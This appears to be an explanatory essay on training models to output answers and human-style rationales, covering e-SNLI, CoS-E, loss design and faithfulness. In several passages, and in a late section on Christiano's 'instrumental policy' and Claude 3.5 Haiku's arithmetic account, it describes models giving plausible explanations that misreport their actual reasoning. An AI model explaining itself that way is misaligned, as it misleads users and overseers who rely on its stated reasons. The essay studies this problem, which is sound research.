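# Training answers on labels and explanations on human rationales: what connects the two outputs

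## What are the two outputs, and what would it mean for them to be connected?

A model that classifies text can also write a sentence or two explaining its choice. The usual way to get both outputs is supervised learning: people supply examples of the output they want, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs come close to the examples. The example answer is the option that people recorded as correct, and the example explanation is a reason that a person wrote down. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe two aims behind such models: to teach a model to explain its own decisions by showing it human explanations, and to raise its accuracy with the extra information those explanations contain. The problem with the first aim is that the people who wrote the examples were explaining the correct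 answer, without knowing what the model would do.

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) is one of the two datasets behind much of the early work. One of its items pairs the sentence "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" with the sentence "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The recorded answer, called the label or gold label, is "contradiction". The item also has a human rationale, which is the reason a person wrote for that answer: "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

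The task is natural language inference. Given one sentence, the premise, the model must decide whether another, the hypothesis, is definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or possibly either (neutral). The sentence pairs come from SNLI, an older corpus built from photo captions. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced it. Crowdworkers read a caption without seeing its photo and wrote new captions to fit each of the three labels. The corpus holds about 570,000 pairs. For roughly a tenth of them, four more people chose a label, and any label with at least three of the five votes became the gold label. The other pairs keep their author's label. Camburu and colleagues added one rationale to each training pair and three to each validation and test pair, along with the words that annotators had highlighted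 as essential. The annotators could see the label as they wrote.

The other dataset consists of multiple-choice commonsense questions with no passage to consult. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) collected 12,247 such questions, with five options each, in *CommonsenseQA*. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, added free-text explanations and word highlights to these questions and named the result CoS-E, for Common Sense Explanations. In one example, the question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human rationale is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

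CoS-E is much smaller than e-SNLI and comes in two versions. Version 1.0 has three options per question and explanations for 7,610 training and 950 validation questions. Version 1.11 has five options per question and explanations for 9,741 training and 1,221 validation questions. Neither has explanations for the test questions. Some of the explanations are junk. Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, cite a question about what one fills with ink to print, for which the recorded explanation is "health complications". Hase and colleagues note that about a fifth of the explanations in version 1.11 belong to a small set of duplicates unrelated to their questions.

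### One model, two heads

A neural network that handles several tasks often has a shared part that turns the input into a list of numbers called features. *Multi-Task Learning for Sparsely-Labeled Time Series* (2026) describes the standard design for the rest of the network, in which each task has its own prediction head that computes an output from those features. When the input is text, the shared part is an encoder. In Camburu and colleagues' model, the encoder converts the premise and the hypothesis into one vector each, and the network joins the two vectors, their absolute difference and their element-by-element product into a single feature vector. The answer head, a small classifier, turns this vector into three probabilities, one per label. The explanation head, a decoder, starts from the same vector and produces a sentence one word at a time.

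A head does not have to be a separate part of the network. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) treats separate output layers and a task-specific string at the start of the input as alternative ways of telling a shared model which task to do. In *QCRD* (2024), one small language model outputs a label when the input begins with a marker for "predict" and an explanation when it begins with a marker for "explain". A language model prompted this way has an answer head and an explanation head in the same sense as a network with two output layers, even though it uses the same parameters for both.

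Training also needs a measure of error, the loss. For the answer, this is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. If the model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.9 on the stick item, the loss is about 0.1; if it gives 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The loss for the explanation head is calculated the same way at every word, for example from the probability that the model gave to "hands" after "Holds a stick implies using". The training procedure adds the two losses, with a weight on each, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the total. This is separate supervision, in which each output has its own target and no term in the total compares the two outputs.

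### Four layouts

Let $x$ be the input, $\hat{y}$ the model's answer and $e$ its explanation. Then $p(e \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to each possible explanation given the input. Authors use different letters and names for the possible designs, but the designs differ only in what each head receives.

| Layout | Answer | Explanation | Can an edit to the explanation change the answer? |
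|---|---|---|---|
| Both outputs from the input alone | $p(\hat{y} \mid x)$ | $p(e \mid x)$ | No |
| Predict-then-explain | $p(\hat{y} \mid x)$ | $p(e \mid x, \hat{y})$ | No |
| Explain-then-predict, explanation only | $p(\hat{y} \mid e)$ | $p(e \mid x)$ | Yes |
| Explain-then-predict, input and explanation | $p(\hat{y} \mid x, e)$ | $p(e \mid x)$ | Yes |

When both outputs come from the input alone, the explanation head has no access to the answer it is supposed to explain. The model in *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) works this way. A prefix determines whether the model produces a label or a rationale, and the model doesn't use either output to generate the other.

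In predict-then-explain, the model predicts the answer first and passes it to the explanation head. Camburu and colleagues do this by putting the label at the start of the explanation as a word. They use the gold label during training and the classifier's prediction afterwards. Narang and colleagues' model writes the answer and explanation in the same order, but as a single piece of text. If the input starts with "explain", the model writes its answer, then the word "explanation", then its reasons. It generates each word based on the earlier ones, so the answer is already available when it starts writing the reasons.

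An explain-then-predict model generates the explanation before the label. In the stricter form, the answer head receives only the explanation, so on the stick item it would have to infer "contradiction" from the remark about sticks and hands. Camburu and colleagues thought this sensible for e-SNLI because most of its explanations show which label the writer had in mind. It suits CoS-E less well. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, point to the hamburger rationale, which its writer meant to complement the question. A model that must choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" without seeing the question is solving a different task.

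In the looser form, the answer head receives the input as well as the explanation. Rajani and colleagues had one language model write an explanation for each question, then gave the question and explanation to a second model, which chose an answer option. Chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer, has the same structure, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) expresses it with the same pair of formulas.

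### Agreement, shared evidence and dependence

People can mean different things when they ask whether an explanation is "connected" to an answer. The most visible connection is agreement, where the explanation argues for the answer the model gave. Narang and colleagues tested for agreement by showing human raters an input, a predicted label and an explanation, and asking whether the explanation supports the label. The raters needed the input because the same explanation can support different labels for different inputs. Camburu and colleagues observe that "A woman is a person" is a good reason for entailment if the premise puts a woman in the park and the hypothesis puts a person there, but an equally good reason for contradiction if the hypothesis says there is no person in the park.

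Agreement means that the explanation supports the model's own answer, which may differ from the label. Suppose a model answers "neutral" on the stick item while its explanation head reproduces the human rationale word for word. The explanation matches its training target but supports the label rather than the model's answer. Hase and colleagues use a case like this to argue against scoring explanations by their similarity to human ones, because when the model's answer is wrong, an explanation scores higher if it supports the human label instead.

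Shared evidence means that the same features of the input drive both outputs. Wiegreffe and colleagues apply this idea to words. If the two outputs are associated, the input words that matter for the answer should also matter for the explanation, and vice versa. The outputs can agree without shared evidence. Camburu and colleagues note that in SNLI the words "nobody" and "sleeping" occur mostly in hypotheses that contradict their premise. A model could similarly learn to answer "contradiction" because of the word "empty-handed", without using the premise, while its explanation head draws on "holds a stick" and writes a sound sentence about hands. The user would get a correct answer and a good reason that played no part in producing it. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, point out more generally that consistent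 outputs can come from different inner workings, possibly from pathways with no parameters in common.

The two heads could also rely on the same evidence and still disagree. Given "holds a stick" and "empty-handed", the answer head might predict "neutral" while the explanation head generates an argument for contradiction. Parcalabescu and Frank add that a model could use shared parameters and still contradict itself.

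Dependence means that the model computes the answer from the explanation, so changing the explanation can change the answer. On the stick item, a model that produces both outputs from the input alone could show perfect agreement and fully shared evidence, yet deleting the sentence about hands from the explanation would not change the answer "contradiction". The same is true of predict-then-explain, where the answer influences the explanation but not the reverse. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) makes a related distinction between "explanatory" faithfulness, which requires the explanation to reflect the model's decision-making, and "causal" faithfulness, which also requires the answer to depend on the explanation. Causal faithfulness is possible only if the system generates the explanation before the answer.

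An answer can depend on an explanation without being connected to it in the other ways. Camburu and colleagues found that their annotators often used stock phrasings, including "implies" as a link between premise and hypothesis in explanations of entailment. An answer head that receives only the explanation could learn to treat that word as a sign of entailment. Given "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed", it would answer "entailment". Replacing "implies" would change the answer, so the answer depends on the explanation, but the explanation supports a different label. An answer head that also receives the input might give the explanation a little weight and base most of its decision on "empty-handed", a word the explanation head had not used. It might also not use the explanation at all, because putting the explanation first makes dependence possible but doesn't guarantee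 it.

### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that many earlier papers had conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that led the model to its answer. One of their examples is a component that learns from human-written explanations to explain a model's decisions. This training favours plausibility but does not guarantee faithfulness. For instance, the human rationale for the stick item is a good reason, but Siegel and colleagues point out that a label can have several equally valid justifications, and that a model might have used a spurious correlation instead of any of them.

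Agreement between the answer and the explanation mostly makes the explanation more plausible, and a careful reader can check it. Shared evidence and dependence are about how the model produces the two outputs, so they are closer to faithfulness, but neither is the same as faithfulness. For example, an answer head that reacts to the word "implies" depends on the explanation, but what the explanation says about hands doesn't affect the answer.

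Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. For similar reasons, they say, nobody can supply correct examples of faithful explanations to train on. They also doubt that any explanation of a complex model will be strictly faithful, and want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, so that an explanation can be faithful enough to be useful for some tasks or inputs. Sun (2026) describes much the same underlying difficulty. Nobody can observe a model's true reasoning and compare an explanation with it, so every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy.

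### Why the difference matters to a user

The distinction matters most in practice when the user cannot check the answer directly and consults the explanation instead. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge acts on reasons that the model never used.

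An unfaithful explanation can still improve a user's decisions, which makes the problem harder to notice. In another invented case, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the answers with nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions as a result, although the highlights don't show how the model decided. The benefit lasts only as long as the nicer-looking highlights accompany correct answers.

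A user who believes an explanation also forms expectations about other cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) bases its definition on such expectations, so that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Someone who reads that holding a stick rules out being empty-handed will suppose that the model compared the two sentences. If the premise is changed to "An adult dressed in black shows two open, empty palms", that person will expect the answer to change too. But a model that was reacting only to "empty-handed" will output "contradiction" again, and its explanation head may well generate another convincing reason.

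## What does the training loss reward, and what does it leave free?

For an input $x$, let $y$ be the label and $h$ the human rationale, and let $q(y \mid x)$ and $q(h \mid x)$ be the probabilities that the answer head and the explanation head give to them. Separate supervision then means making this combined loss small:

$$L = a\,L_{\text{label}} + (1-a)\,L_{\text{explanation}} = -a\log q(y \mid x) - (1-a)\log q(h \mid x)$$

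The weight $a$ lies between 0 and 1. Hase and colleagues tuned it for accuracy and arrived at 0.5 on both e-SNLI and CoS-E. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* uses the same loss, written as $L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{rationale}}$, but its rationales come from a large language model instead of people. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 is equivalent to setting $a$ to 0.5.

The choice of weight affects how well each head learns. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) points out that training code commonly averages the loss over all tokens (words or word fragments), so long rationales outweigh the labels. If a label takes one token and its rationale takes twenty, the label gets 1/21 of the weight. The paper's remedy, Align, puts an item's label and rationale in the same training batch, calculates a loss for each and adds the two. Neither Align nor any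 value of $a$ makes the loss compare the two outputs.

### What the average loss depends on

Suppose that many people label and explain the same input. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the share who choose each label and $p(h \mid x)$ the share who write each rationale. The expected loss on that input is

$$\mathbb{E}[L \mid x] = -a\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log q(y \mid x) \;-\; (1-a)\sum_h p(h \mid x)\log q(h \mid x)$$

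The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the two quantities are related, so the expected loss splits into a label part and a rationale part. Each part is lowest when its head's probabilities match people's. Neither part contains the joint distribution $p(y, h \mid x)$, which gives how often each label comes with each rationale. Shuffling the rationales for this input among the people who wrote them would therefore leave the expected loss unchanged, even if some "neutral" votes ended up with arguments for entailment.

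The loss doesn't use the model's own answer or explanation either. The answer loss depends on the probability the model gives to the label, whichever option it would have picked. The explanation loss depends on the probability the explanation head gives to each word of the human rationale, given the words before it. This kind of training never produces a finished answer and explanation to compare.

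### Equal losses with different rates of disagreement

An invented example shows how much the training loss leaves free. A task has two possible answers. The answer head is right on 90% of items, and the explanation head's output supports the right answer on 85% and the wrong one on the other 15%.

If the two heads make errors independently, they disagree on 22% of items. Only the answer is right on some of these ($0.90 \times 0.15 = 0.135$), and only the explanation is right on the rest ($0.10 \times 0.85 = 0.085$). When the answer is wrong, the explanation contradicts it 85% of the time. But the errors could also overlap as much as possible, with the explanation wrong wherever the answer is wrong, or not overlap at all.

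| Out of 1,000 items | Independent errors | Explanation fails wherever the answer fails | Errors never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 765 | 850 | 750 |
| Only the answer right | 135 | 50 | 150 |
| Only the explanation right | 85 | 0 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 100 | 0 |
| Answer and explanation disagree | 22% | 5% | 25% |
| Wrong answers that the explanation argues against | 85% | 0% | 100% |

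Suppose the answer head always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.9. As before, its loss is about 0.1 when it is right and 2.3 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.325. Suppose the explanation loss is 20 when the explanation head favours the right side and 30 when it favours the wrong one, for an average of 21.5. With $a = 0.5$, the combined loss is about 10.9 in all three columns. Moving an explanation error from one item to another changes which items have a high loss but leaves the total unchanged.

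Accuracy limits disagreement indirectly. The heads can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates, which is 25% here. If the answer head were right on 99% of items and the explanation head on 98%, the limit would be 3%. But the explanations would then contradict a larger share of the remaining wrong answers. If the heads' errors are independent, that share would rise from 85% to 98%, because the explanation head would support the right answer more often.

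Less disagreement between the answer and the explanation is not always better for the user. If the explanation is wrong whenever the answer is wrong, the user gets an argument for every wrong answer. If the errors were independent, the two outputs would sometimes disagree, which could at least warn the user.

### Clashes without any errors

The 90/85 example depends on mistakes, but two heads can clash even when both reach the lowest possible loss. Suppose people split 60/40 between entailment and neutral on some input, and each person writes a reason for their own choice, so every label agrees with its rationale. At the lowest possible loss, the answer head gives entailment a probability of 0.6, and the explanation head puts 0.6 of its probability on arguments for entailment. If the model draws an answer and an explanation independently, they clash with probability $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4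 \times 0.6 = 0.48$.

Splits like this occur in the data. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 1,514 items from SNLI's development set of roughly 10,000. Only three of five people had chosen the gold label for each of these items. In one item, the premise describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis has the person "falling to safety". The original votes were three for entailment and two for neutral, and the new votes split 50 to 50. The new majority differed from the old one on a quarter of the 1,514 items.

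Each e-SNLI training pair has only one label and one rationale, so a model would learn such a split from many similar items. Nie and colleagues also found that the models they tested reproduced the distribution of human opinions poorly. The 48% therefore assumes ideal training. If both heads were overconfident and put 0.9 on entailment, they would clash 18% of the time.

Researchers in machine translation ran into the same problem with models that generate all the words of a sentence at once. "Thank you" can become "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank" in German, and *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2017) notes that a model which picks each word independently can't allow both without also allowing "Danke Dank". Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Learning of Non-Autoregressive Transformers*, prove that the best such a model can do is to match the distribution of each word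 on its own, losing all the dependence between words. Applied to a label and a rationale, the amount lost is

$$C = H(y \mid x) + H(h \mid x) - H(y, h \mid x)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. $C$ is the information that the label and the rationale carry about each other once the input is known. In the 60/40 example it is 0.97 bits, almost a full yes-or-no answer. When everyone chooses the same label, it is zero, because the rationale can't reveal anything more about the label.

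A shared encoder doesn't recover this information. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (Khan, 2026) shows that when separate heads read the same features, any dependence between the targets that the features don't account for raises the lowest total loss the heads can reach. In the 60/40 example, the features come from the input, which doesn't determine which side a particular draw will take.

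A model could instead always output its most probable answer and its most probable explanation. This prevents some clashes, but not all. Suppose the 60% who choose entailment are split evenly among ten wordings of the explanation, each with a probability of 6%, while the 40% who choose neutral are split evenly between two, each with a probability of 20%. The most probable answer is then "entailment", but the most probable explanation argues for neutral.

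### Giving the explanation head the answer

Predict-then-explain changes the loss for the explanation from $-\log q(h \mid x)$ to $-\log q(h \mid x, y)$, so a head that has learned which reasons go with which label now gets a lower loss than one that hasn't. In the 60/40 example, the model draws an answer and then an explanation from those that people gave for that answer, so the clash rate falls from 48% to zero. Narang and colleagues get the same conditioning without changing the loss function, because their model writes its answer before its reasons.

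Wrong answers are a harder case. The explanation head trains on gold labels, so when the model wrongly answers "neutral" on the stick item, the head has to explain that item with a label for which training included no human rationale. It has to generalize from other neutral items, and the training loss doesn't measure whether it does.

The loss may do little to reward the head for using the answer. The label can lower the ideal explanation loss by at most $C$, which is zero on an input where everyone agrees. On such an input, a head that can work out the right answer from the two sentences gains nothing from being given it. Real heads work it out imperfectly, so in practice the loss gives some reward for using the label, but they don't always use it. *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (2023) gives an e-SNLI example in which a model wrote the same explanation,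 one indicating a contradiction, for both "neutral" and "contradiction". With an extra training term designed to make the model sensitive to the label, the explanation matched the label the model was given.

If the head always follows the answer, the disagreement in the 90/85 example disappears. Every wrong answer then comes with an argument for it, and the two outputs may still rest on different evidence.

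### A right answer for another reason

One output in Narang and colleagues' paper shows how this could happen. The premise describes a person about to roll a bowling ball, and the hypothesis is "A person is napping on the couch." Their model correctly answers "contradiction" and gives the sound reason that a person cannot nap and get ready to bowl at the same time.

Like the answer head that reacts to "empty-handed", another answer head could use a shortcut and output "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis mentions sleep. It could then pass this answer to an explanation head that reads both sentences and writes the same explanation about bowling. The label loss would be as low as if the answer head had compared the sentences, the explanation loss would be as low as before, and the outputs would agree. But deleting the premise would leave the answer unchanged while removing the fact the explanation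 relies on. Nothing suggests that Narang and colleagues' model works this way on this item, but its output and loss would be the same if it did.

SNLI has many such shortcuts. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67% of test items, against 34% for always guessing the most common label. The words "no" and "never" point to contradiction, as do "nobody" and "sleeping", which Camburu and colleagues noticed. Crowdworkers could use "sleeping" to contradict almost any activity. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports much the same list of negative words from a newer hypothesis-only model.

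Models that receive both sentences seem to use these clues too. Gururangan and colleagues split the test items by whether their hypothesis-only classifier had labeled them correctly. The best of three established models was right on 93.4% of the items the classifier got right, but only 72.7% of the rest. Part of that gap may be because the remaining items are harder in other ways.

The loss penalises a shortcut only on items where it gives the wrong answer. A head that used nothing else would do badly overall, but a head can learn to compare the sentences on some items and react to a word that gives away the label on others. Its explanations need not show which it did on a given item.

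### Do shared parameters connect the outputs?

If the loss doesn't connect the answer and the explanation, only the network itself could. Two heads with shared parameters might draw on the same evidence.

Wiegreffe and colleagues explain why this expectation isn't safe. They cite Narang and colleagues, who warn that their model might invent a reasonable-sounding explanation instead of describing what caused its prediction. Wiegreffe and colleagues add that a large model with more parameters than it needs could learn to predict labels and imitate human rationales equally well without relying on shared information. They conclude that nobody should treat such a model's explanations as faithful without further tests.

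Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, study linear regression tasks that share one module, whose capacity is the number of features it outputs. If the module outputs at least as many features as there are tasks, one of the best solutions gives every task exactly what it would have learned alone. They infer that designers must limit the module's capacity to force information to pass between tasks.

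The proof shows only that such a solution exists, not that training finds it. Two tasks learned separately might also come to rely on the same evidence because it is the best evidence for both. But the proof does show that a shared module and a low total loss don't guarantee a connection.

The opposing argument is that learning one representation for both outputs should take fewer parameters and examples than learning two. A model has to detect that holding a stick conflicts with being empty-handed both to label the stick item properly and to write the human rationale. The two targets also overlap heavily, since Hase and colleagues estimate that a model can predict the label from the human explanation alone on about 97% of e-SNLI items.

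Under Khan's main inequality, the information that the shared features carry about each target, summed over the targets, can't exceed the capacity of the features plus the overlap between the targets. Sharing therefore helps most when the overlap is large and capacity is limited. With three possible labels, however, the overlap between label and rationale can't exceed about 1.6 bits per item, and a modern encoder has room to store that twice. The larger saving would be in the computation that compares the two sentences, which the inequality doesn't measure.

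Some evidence suggests that extra capacity doesn't make a model handle tasks more separately. *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning* (2021) found that each increase in the capacity of image models trained on several domains brought more useful transfer, though the gains shrank. In language models, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) identified internal features that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for the same concept in English, French and Chinese. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

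By contrast, another example in the same work shows Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 along two internal paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. The example fits the worry well because one set of parameters produces both the sum and an account of a different procedure. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku isn't a two-headed classifier, and the researchers' method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

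The two kinds of evidence are compatible. A concept such as smallness is useful in every language, so a model benefits from representing it once. The schoolbook method of addition helps a model write the explanation, but the model can compute the sum without it. The two outputs are likely to share computation where both targets require it, and human rationales require the model's actual computation only when the model solves the problem as people do. Shared parameters can connect the outputs more closely if the training target requires it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found that models trained to describe their own internals generally did better than other models trained to describe those same internals.

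Work in computer vision supports Parcalabescu and Frank's point that a model with shared parameters can still contradict itself. *TriangleNet* (2022) cites several studies which found that networks with a common representation don't necessarily make consistent predictions for different tasks, because training didn't enforce consistency. Some researchers had speculated that such networks would be consistent automatically.

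An accuracy gain from training the two heads together wouldn't show that the model uses the same evidence to reach the answer and to justify it, because the heads might share only grammar and word meanings, which help both. A better test would change the evidence inside the model and observe both outputs. Anthropic's researchers did this for the answer alone when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. In a model with an answer head and an explanation head, the test would also check whether the explanation changes to match. Wiegreffe and colleagues instead change the input, by adding noise and removing important words.

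Repeating such a test at several model sizes would further distinguish the two arguments. As the shared part of the model grows, the link should weaken if excess capacity lets the heads use different representations, but hold or strengthen if using one representation is the simpler solution. The most informative items would have a telltale word that suggests a different answer from the one the premise supports, such as a premise about a man asleep on a couch followed by the hypothesis "A man is napping".

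## What do human-written explanations teach, and do they improve the answers?

How people wrote the training targets matters if two heads share only as much computation as those targets require. For e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues hired 6,325 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to justify labels the workers could already see. Their rationales are therefore evidence about why a label is right, not about why a model would choose it.

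A human-written explanation may not match the reasons that led people to the label. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) calls an explanation "ecologically valid" if the same person chose the label and explained it, and notes that many datasets instead collect reasons for a fixed label. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) asked people to explain labels they had chosen themselves, and collected 1,415 explanations for 122 items from a natural language inference dataset other than e-SNLI, with at least ten per item. Annotators sometimes chose the same label for different reasons. An e-SNLI training pair records only one reason, so a model is trained to give that reason even if it reached the right answer through different but sound reasoning.

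### How people wrote the e-SNLI explanations

Camburu and colleagues wanted workers to focus on what wasn't obvious. An explanation of an entailment had to cover every part of the hypothesis that was missing from the premise. For neutral and contradictory pairs, one good point was enough. Explanations also had to make sense on their own, so the researchers preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women".

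Workers first highlighted the words they considered essential, then wrote an explanation that had to contain at least half of those words, plus others to link them. For a contradiction, they had to highlight at least one word from each sentence; for an entailment, at least one from the premise; and for a neutral pair, only words from the hypothesis. The researchers believed these constraints put workers in the right frame of mind. The constraints probably also made the wording of an explanation depend on its label.

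Some workers used templates, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]" for neutral pairs. Camburu and colleagues searched the whole dataset for explanations that closely matched a known template and collected new ones for the 11% they found. They also graded 1,000 random explanations by hand, giving partial credit for incomplete ones, and found an error rate of 9.62% overall and 19.55% for entailments. Workers had an incentive to be brief and often gave only one of the arguments that an entailment required. Many entailed hypotheses also add almost nothing to the premise, and workers tended to restate them instead of explaining the entailment. An explanation head that fits this data well will reproduce these flaws.

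### Explanations are harder to guess than labels

A classifier that reads only the hypothesis gets about two-thirds of SNLI labels right. Camburu and colleagues tested whether the same shortcut works for explanations. They trained two networks with the same encoder on the hypothesis alone, one to predict the label and the other to write an explanation. On the first 100 test items, the label network got 66 right, while the explanation network scored only 6.83 out of 100, counting partial credit.

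Part of this gap exists because there are only three possible labels but countless possible explanations, not because of shortcuts. A fairer comparison is with networks that read both sentences. Camburu and colleagues' two-headed model got 80 of the same 100 labels right, and a network trained only to write explanations scored 49.8% for its explanations. Removing the premise therefore reduces label accuracy relatively little but eliminates almost all correct explanations.

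So the explanation loss rewards using the premise more strongly than the label loss does, but only in the explanation head. The answer head could still react to the word "sleeping" alone. A good explanation of a contradiction is therefore evidence that the model used the premise somewhere, but much weaker evidence that the answer depended on it.

The explanation head can also learn to imitate the annotators' wording without learning to explain correctly. Camburu and colleagues used BLEU, which scores how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts. Compared with two human explanations per item, their two-headed model's explanations scored 22.40 and a third human explanation scored 22.51, so by this measure the model matched the annotators' wording about as closely as they matched one another's. Yet on the items that the model had labeled correctly, only 34.68% of its explanations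 were correct.

### Explanations that give away the answer

Human explanations often reveal the label to someone who hasn't seen the input. Hase and colleagues estimated this label leakage by having T5, a pretrained language model, predict the answer from the explanation alone. It was right for about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI. They don't consider leakage a fault in itself, because a good reason for an answer usually points to that answer. But a model trained on these explanations can learn which phrases go with which label, which is easier than learning what in the input makes the label right.

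People's judgments don't separate the two well. Hase and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate explanations of 200 items from each dataset on a five-point scale. Each item had five explanations, four from models and one from a person, and the workers didn't know which was which. Leakage predicted the ratings better than any other measure the researchers compared, including whether the explanation and the input together allowed T5 to predict the answer, which is closer to what a user needs. The effect of leakage was statistically significant but small. Leaking explanations averaged 2.58 against 2.44 for the others on the commonsense questions, and 3.21 against 3.02 on e-SNLI.

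Hase and colleagues suggest that leakage may also explain why models have trouble learning from human explanations, because a model may focus on whatever gives away the answer at the expense of everything else. Their measure of explanation quality corrects for leakage.

### Reporting or imitating

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a more general problem with learning from human answers in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021). He imagines training an AI system to do a task, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world. People write the training answers, and only for questions they can answer reliably. The hope is that the system will then report everything it has learned. If it bought a stock because it predicted a merger, it should mention the merger when someone asks.

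Two policies fit this training data. Under what Christiano calls the intended policy, the system honestly puts its own model of the world into words. Under the instrumental policy, it answers well only because that gives a low loss, for instance by predicting what a person would answer. The two policies give the same answers wherever people are right, but differ on questions that people couldn't have answered on their own. If the system had inferred the merger from signals that no person would notice, an honest report would mention the merger, while a prediction of a human answer would leave it out.

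Honest reporting, the intended policy, may be natural for a system to learn. There may be a simple way to translate the system's knowledge into language, and a system that does so gets a low loss if the training answers are good. Christiano reports that many researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect capable models to generalize this way.

He gives two reasons why training might produce the instrumental policy instead. People make predictable mistakes, and a system that reproduces those mistakes gets a lower loss than one that answers truthfully. Also, a system whose main task already involves predicting people can reuse that ability, whereas it might have to develop a new one to put its knowledge into words. A different loss function wouldn't necessarily help, because a system could learn to exploit any loss on questions where people can't tell good answers from bad ones.

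Christiano had already sketched a remedy in which two heads share one model of the world. One head reports what is true and the other predicts what people would answer. The first step removes imitation's advantage by requiring the heads to agree on questions that people answer correctly. Knowing how to describe the world truthfully then narrows down how people must be using language, so the honest head offsets part of the complexity it adds. In his illustration, specifying the honest head takes 10,000 bits and specifying the imitating head takes 1,000, but the required agreement saves 10,000 bits elsewhere, so the total is about the same as for imitation alone.

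The second step adds items where a slower, more careful labeling process has corrected ordinary people's mistakes, so imitating ordinary people no longer fits the data. In the third step, people compare pairs of answers and judge only when they are confident, which makes them less likely to penalize an honest answer they wrongly think is false.

Christiano acknowledges a gap in each step. The first can at best put honesty on an equal footing with imitation, the second depends on several bold assumptions, and he had no clean method for the third. In the later essay he doubts that he succeeded, though he remains fairly optimistic that some approach can solve these two problems. He adds that the strategy could fail for many other reasons.

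Christiano says explicitly that he isn't asking the system to explain why it made a decision. But training an explanation head raises a similar problem, because the head could learn either to describe what led to the answer or to write what a person would write. Both of his reasons for expecting imitation apply. First, a pretrained language model has already seen how people justify their answers, so it has little more to learn to imitate them. The second reason, mistakes in the data, is a bigger problem here than in his setting. With questions about the world, a trainer can choose ones that people answer correctly, and honest reporting will match nearly all of those answers. A faithful explanation matches a human rationale only if the model solved the item in the way the annotator describes. If the answer head chose "contradiction" because of the word "sleeping", an accurate explanation would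 mention that word and get a high loss, while a sound argument about the premise would get a low one.

The trainer can't remove these items because nobody knows which ones they are. Christiano's remedy doesn't transfer directly for the same reason. It needs a set of items on which the honest head and the imitating head should agree, and people have no reliable way to assemble such a set for explanations of a model's own decisions.

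### What rationales do for accuracy

Human rationales might still teach a model the task even if they don't teach it to describe itself, but the early results were disappointing. Over five training runs, Camburu and colleagues' model averaged 84.01% accuracy on the SNLI test set without explanations and 83.96% with them. They still saw this as a success because the model now produced explanations without losing accuracy. Hase and colleagues tried four layouts with T5-Base, a version of T5 with 220 million parameters, and found no statistically significant change in accuracy. The largest differences were losses of 0.47 points on e-SNLI and 2.10 points on the commonsense questions. Another method, which used the human explanations only to improve accuracy, also brought no significant gain.

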